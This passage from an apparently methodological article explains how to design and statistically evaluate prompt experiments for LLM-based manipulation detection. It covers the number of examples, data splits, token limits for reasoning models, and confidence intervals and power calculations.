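The definition raised Gemma's score by 7.5 points without examples but by only 0.7 points with them. The difference between those two effects, −6.8 points, is the interaction. A team that tested the definition only with two or eight examples would have thought it nearly useless and missed a better zero-shot prompt.

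Bateni also reports a score of 94.3% for Llama with the most similar examples, but drew them from the test sentences themselves. Because HateCheck fills in templates, an example could differ from the sentence to be judged by a single verb. Each setting also ran only once. Both problems are avoidable, and a stronger design for manipulation detection might look like this:

- **Prompts:** zero, two, eight and 32 examples in total (for two labels, zero, one, four and 16 per class), each combined with a bare question, a short definition and a refined codebook.
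- **Data:** one set of texts to draw examples from, a second for revising and choosing prompts, and a third that the team uses only once, for the final scores. Near-duplicates and texts from the same source stay in the same set.
- **Draws:** at least five random sets of examples for each count, in shuffled order, with the same sets used for all three kinds of instructions.
- **Answers:** room for the model to finish, a label for texts that aren't manipulative, and separate counts of refusals and unreadable answers.
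- **Results:** precision, recall and macro-F1 beside the constant baseline, all with intervals.

The output token limit matters more with current models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) allowed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 up to 24,000 tokens. For Claude, the limit covered the reasoning as well as the answer, so a limit of five or 20 tokens could leave no answer. Claude Opus 5 also doesn't accept a temperature setting, so a team can't set it to 0 and may need repeated runs to see how much the answers vary.

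The number of texts sets the limit on what the test can detect. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n texts is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a detector is 80% accurate on 200 texts, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, so the 95% interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%. Recall is less certain because it depends only on the manipulative texts. If 30 of the 200 are manipulative and the detector catches 24, recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 14 points either way.

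When two prompts run on the same texts, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the texts that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose a new prompt, tested on 200 texts, fixes 20 of the old prompt's errors and makes 12 new ones. It gets eight more texts right, a gain of four percentage points, with a standard error of √(20 + 12 − 8²/200) / 200 = 0.028, or 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.5 to 9.5 points, so the new prompt could be slightly worse. At the same rates, a test would need about 780 texts to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, which is close to Dwivedi and Soni's estimate.

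Testing on more texts doesn't remove the variation caused by the choice of examples. If different sets of examples change accuracy with a standard deviation of five points, a single set tested on 1,000 texts still leaves an interval of about ten points either way. Averaging over five sets halves that interval. For 1,000 test texts, the whole design would take 48,000 requests (three zero-shot prompts and 45 with examples per text), about four times as many as Roslan and Mohd made.

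If the refined codebook and 32 examples then beat the two-shot prompt by 15 points, the two-shot score understated what the model can do. If they gain only two or three points and the confidence interval rules out a much larger gain, the team has good reason to look for the problem in the labels, the missing context or the model.
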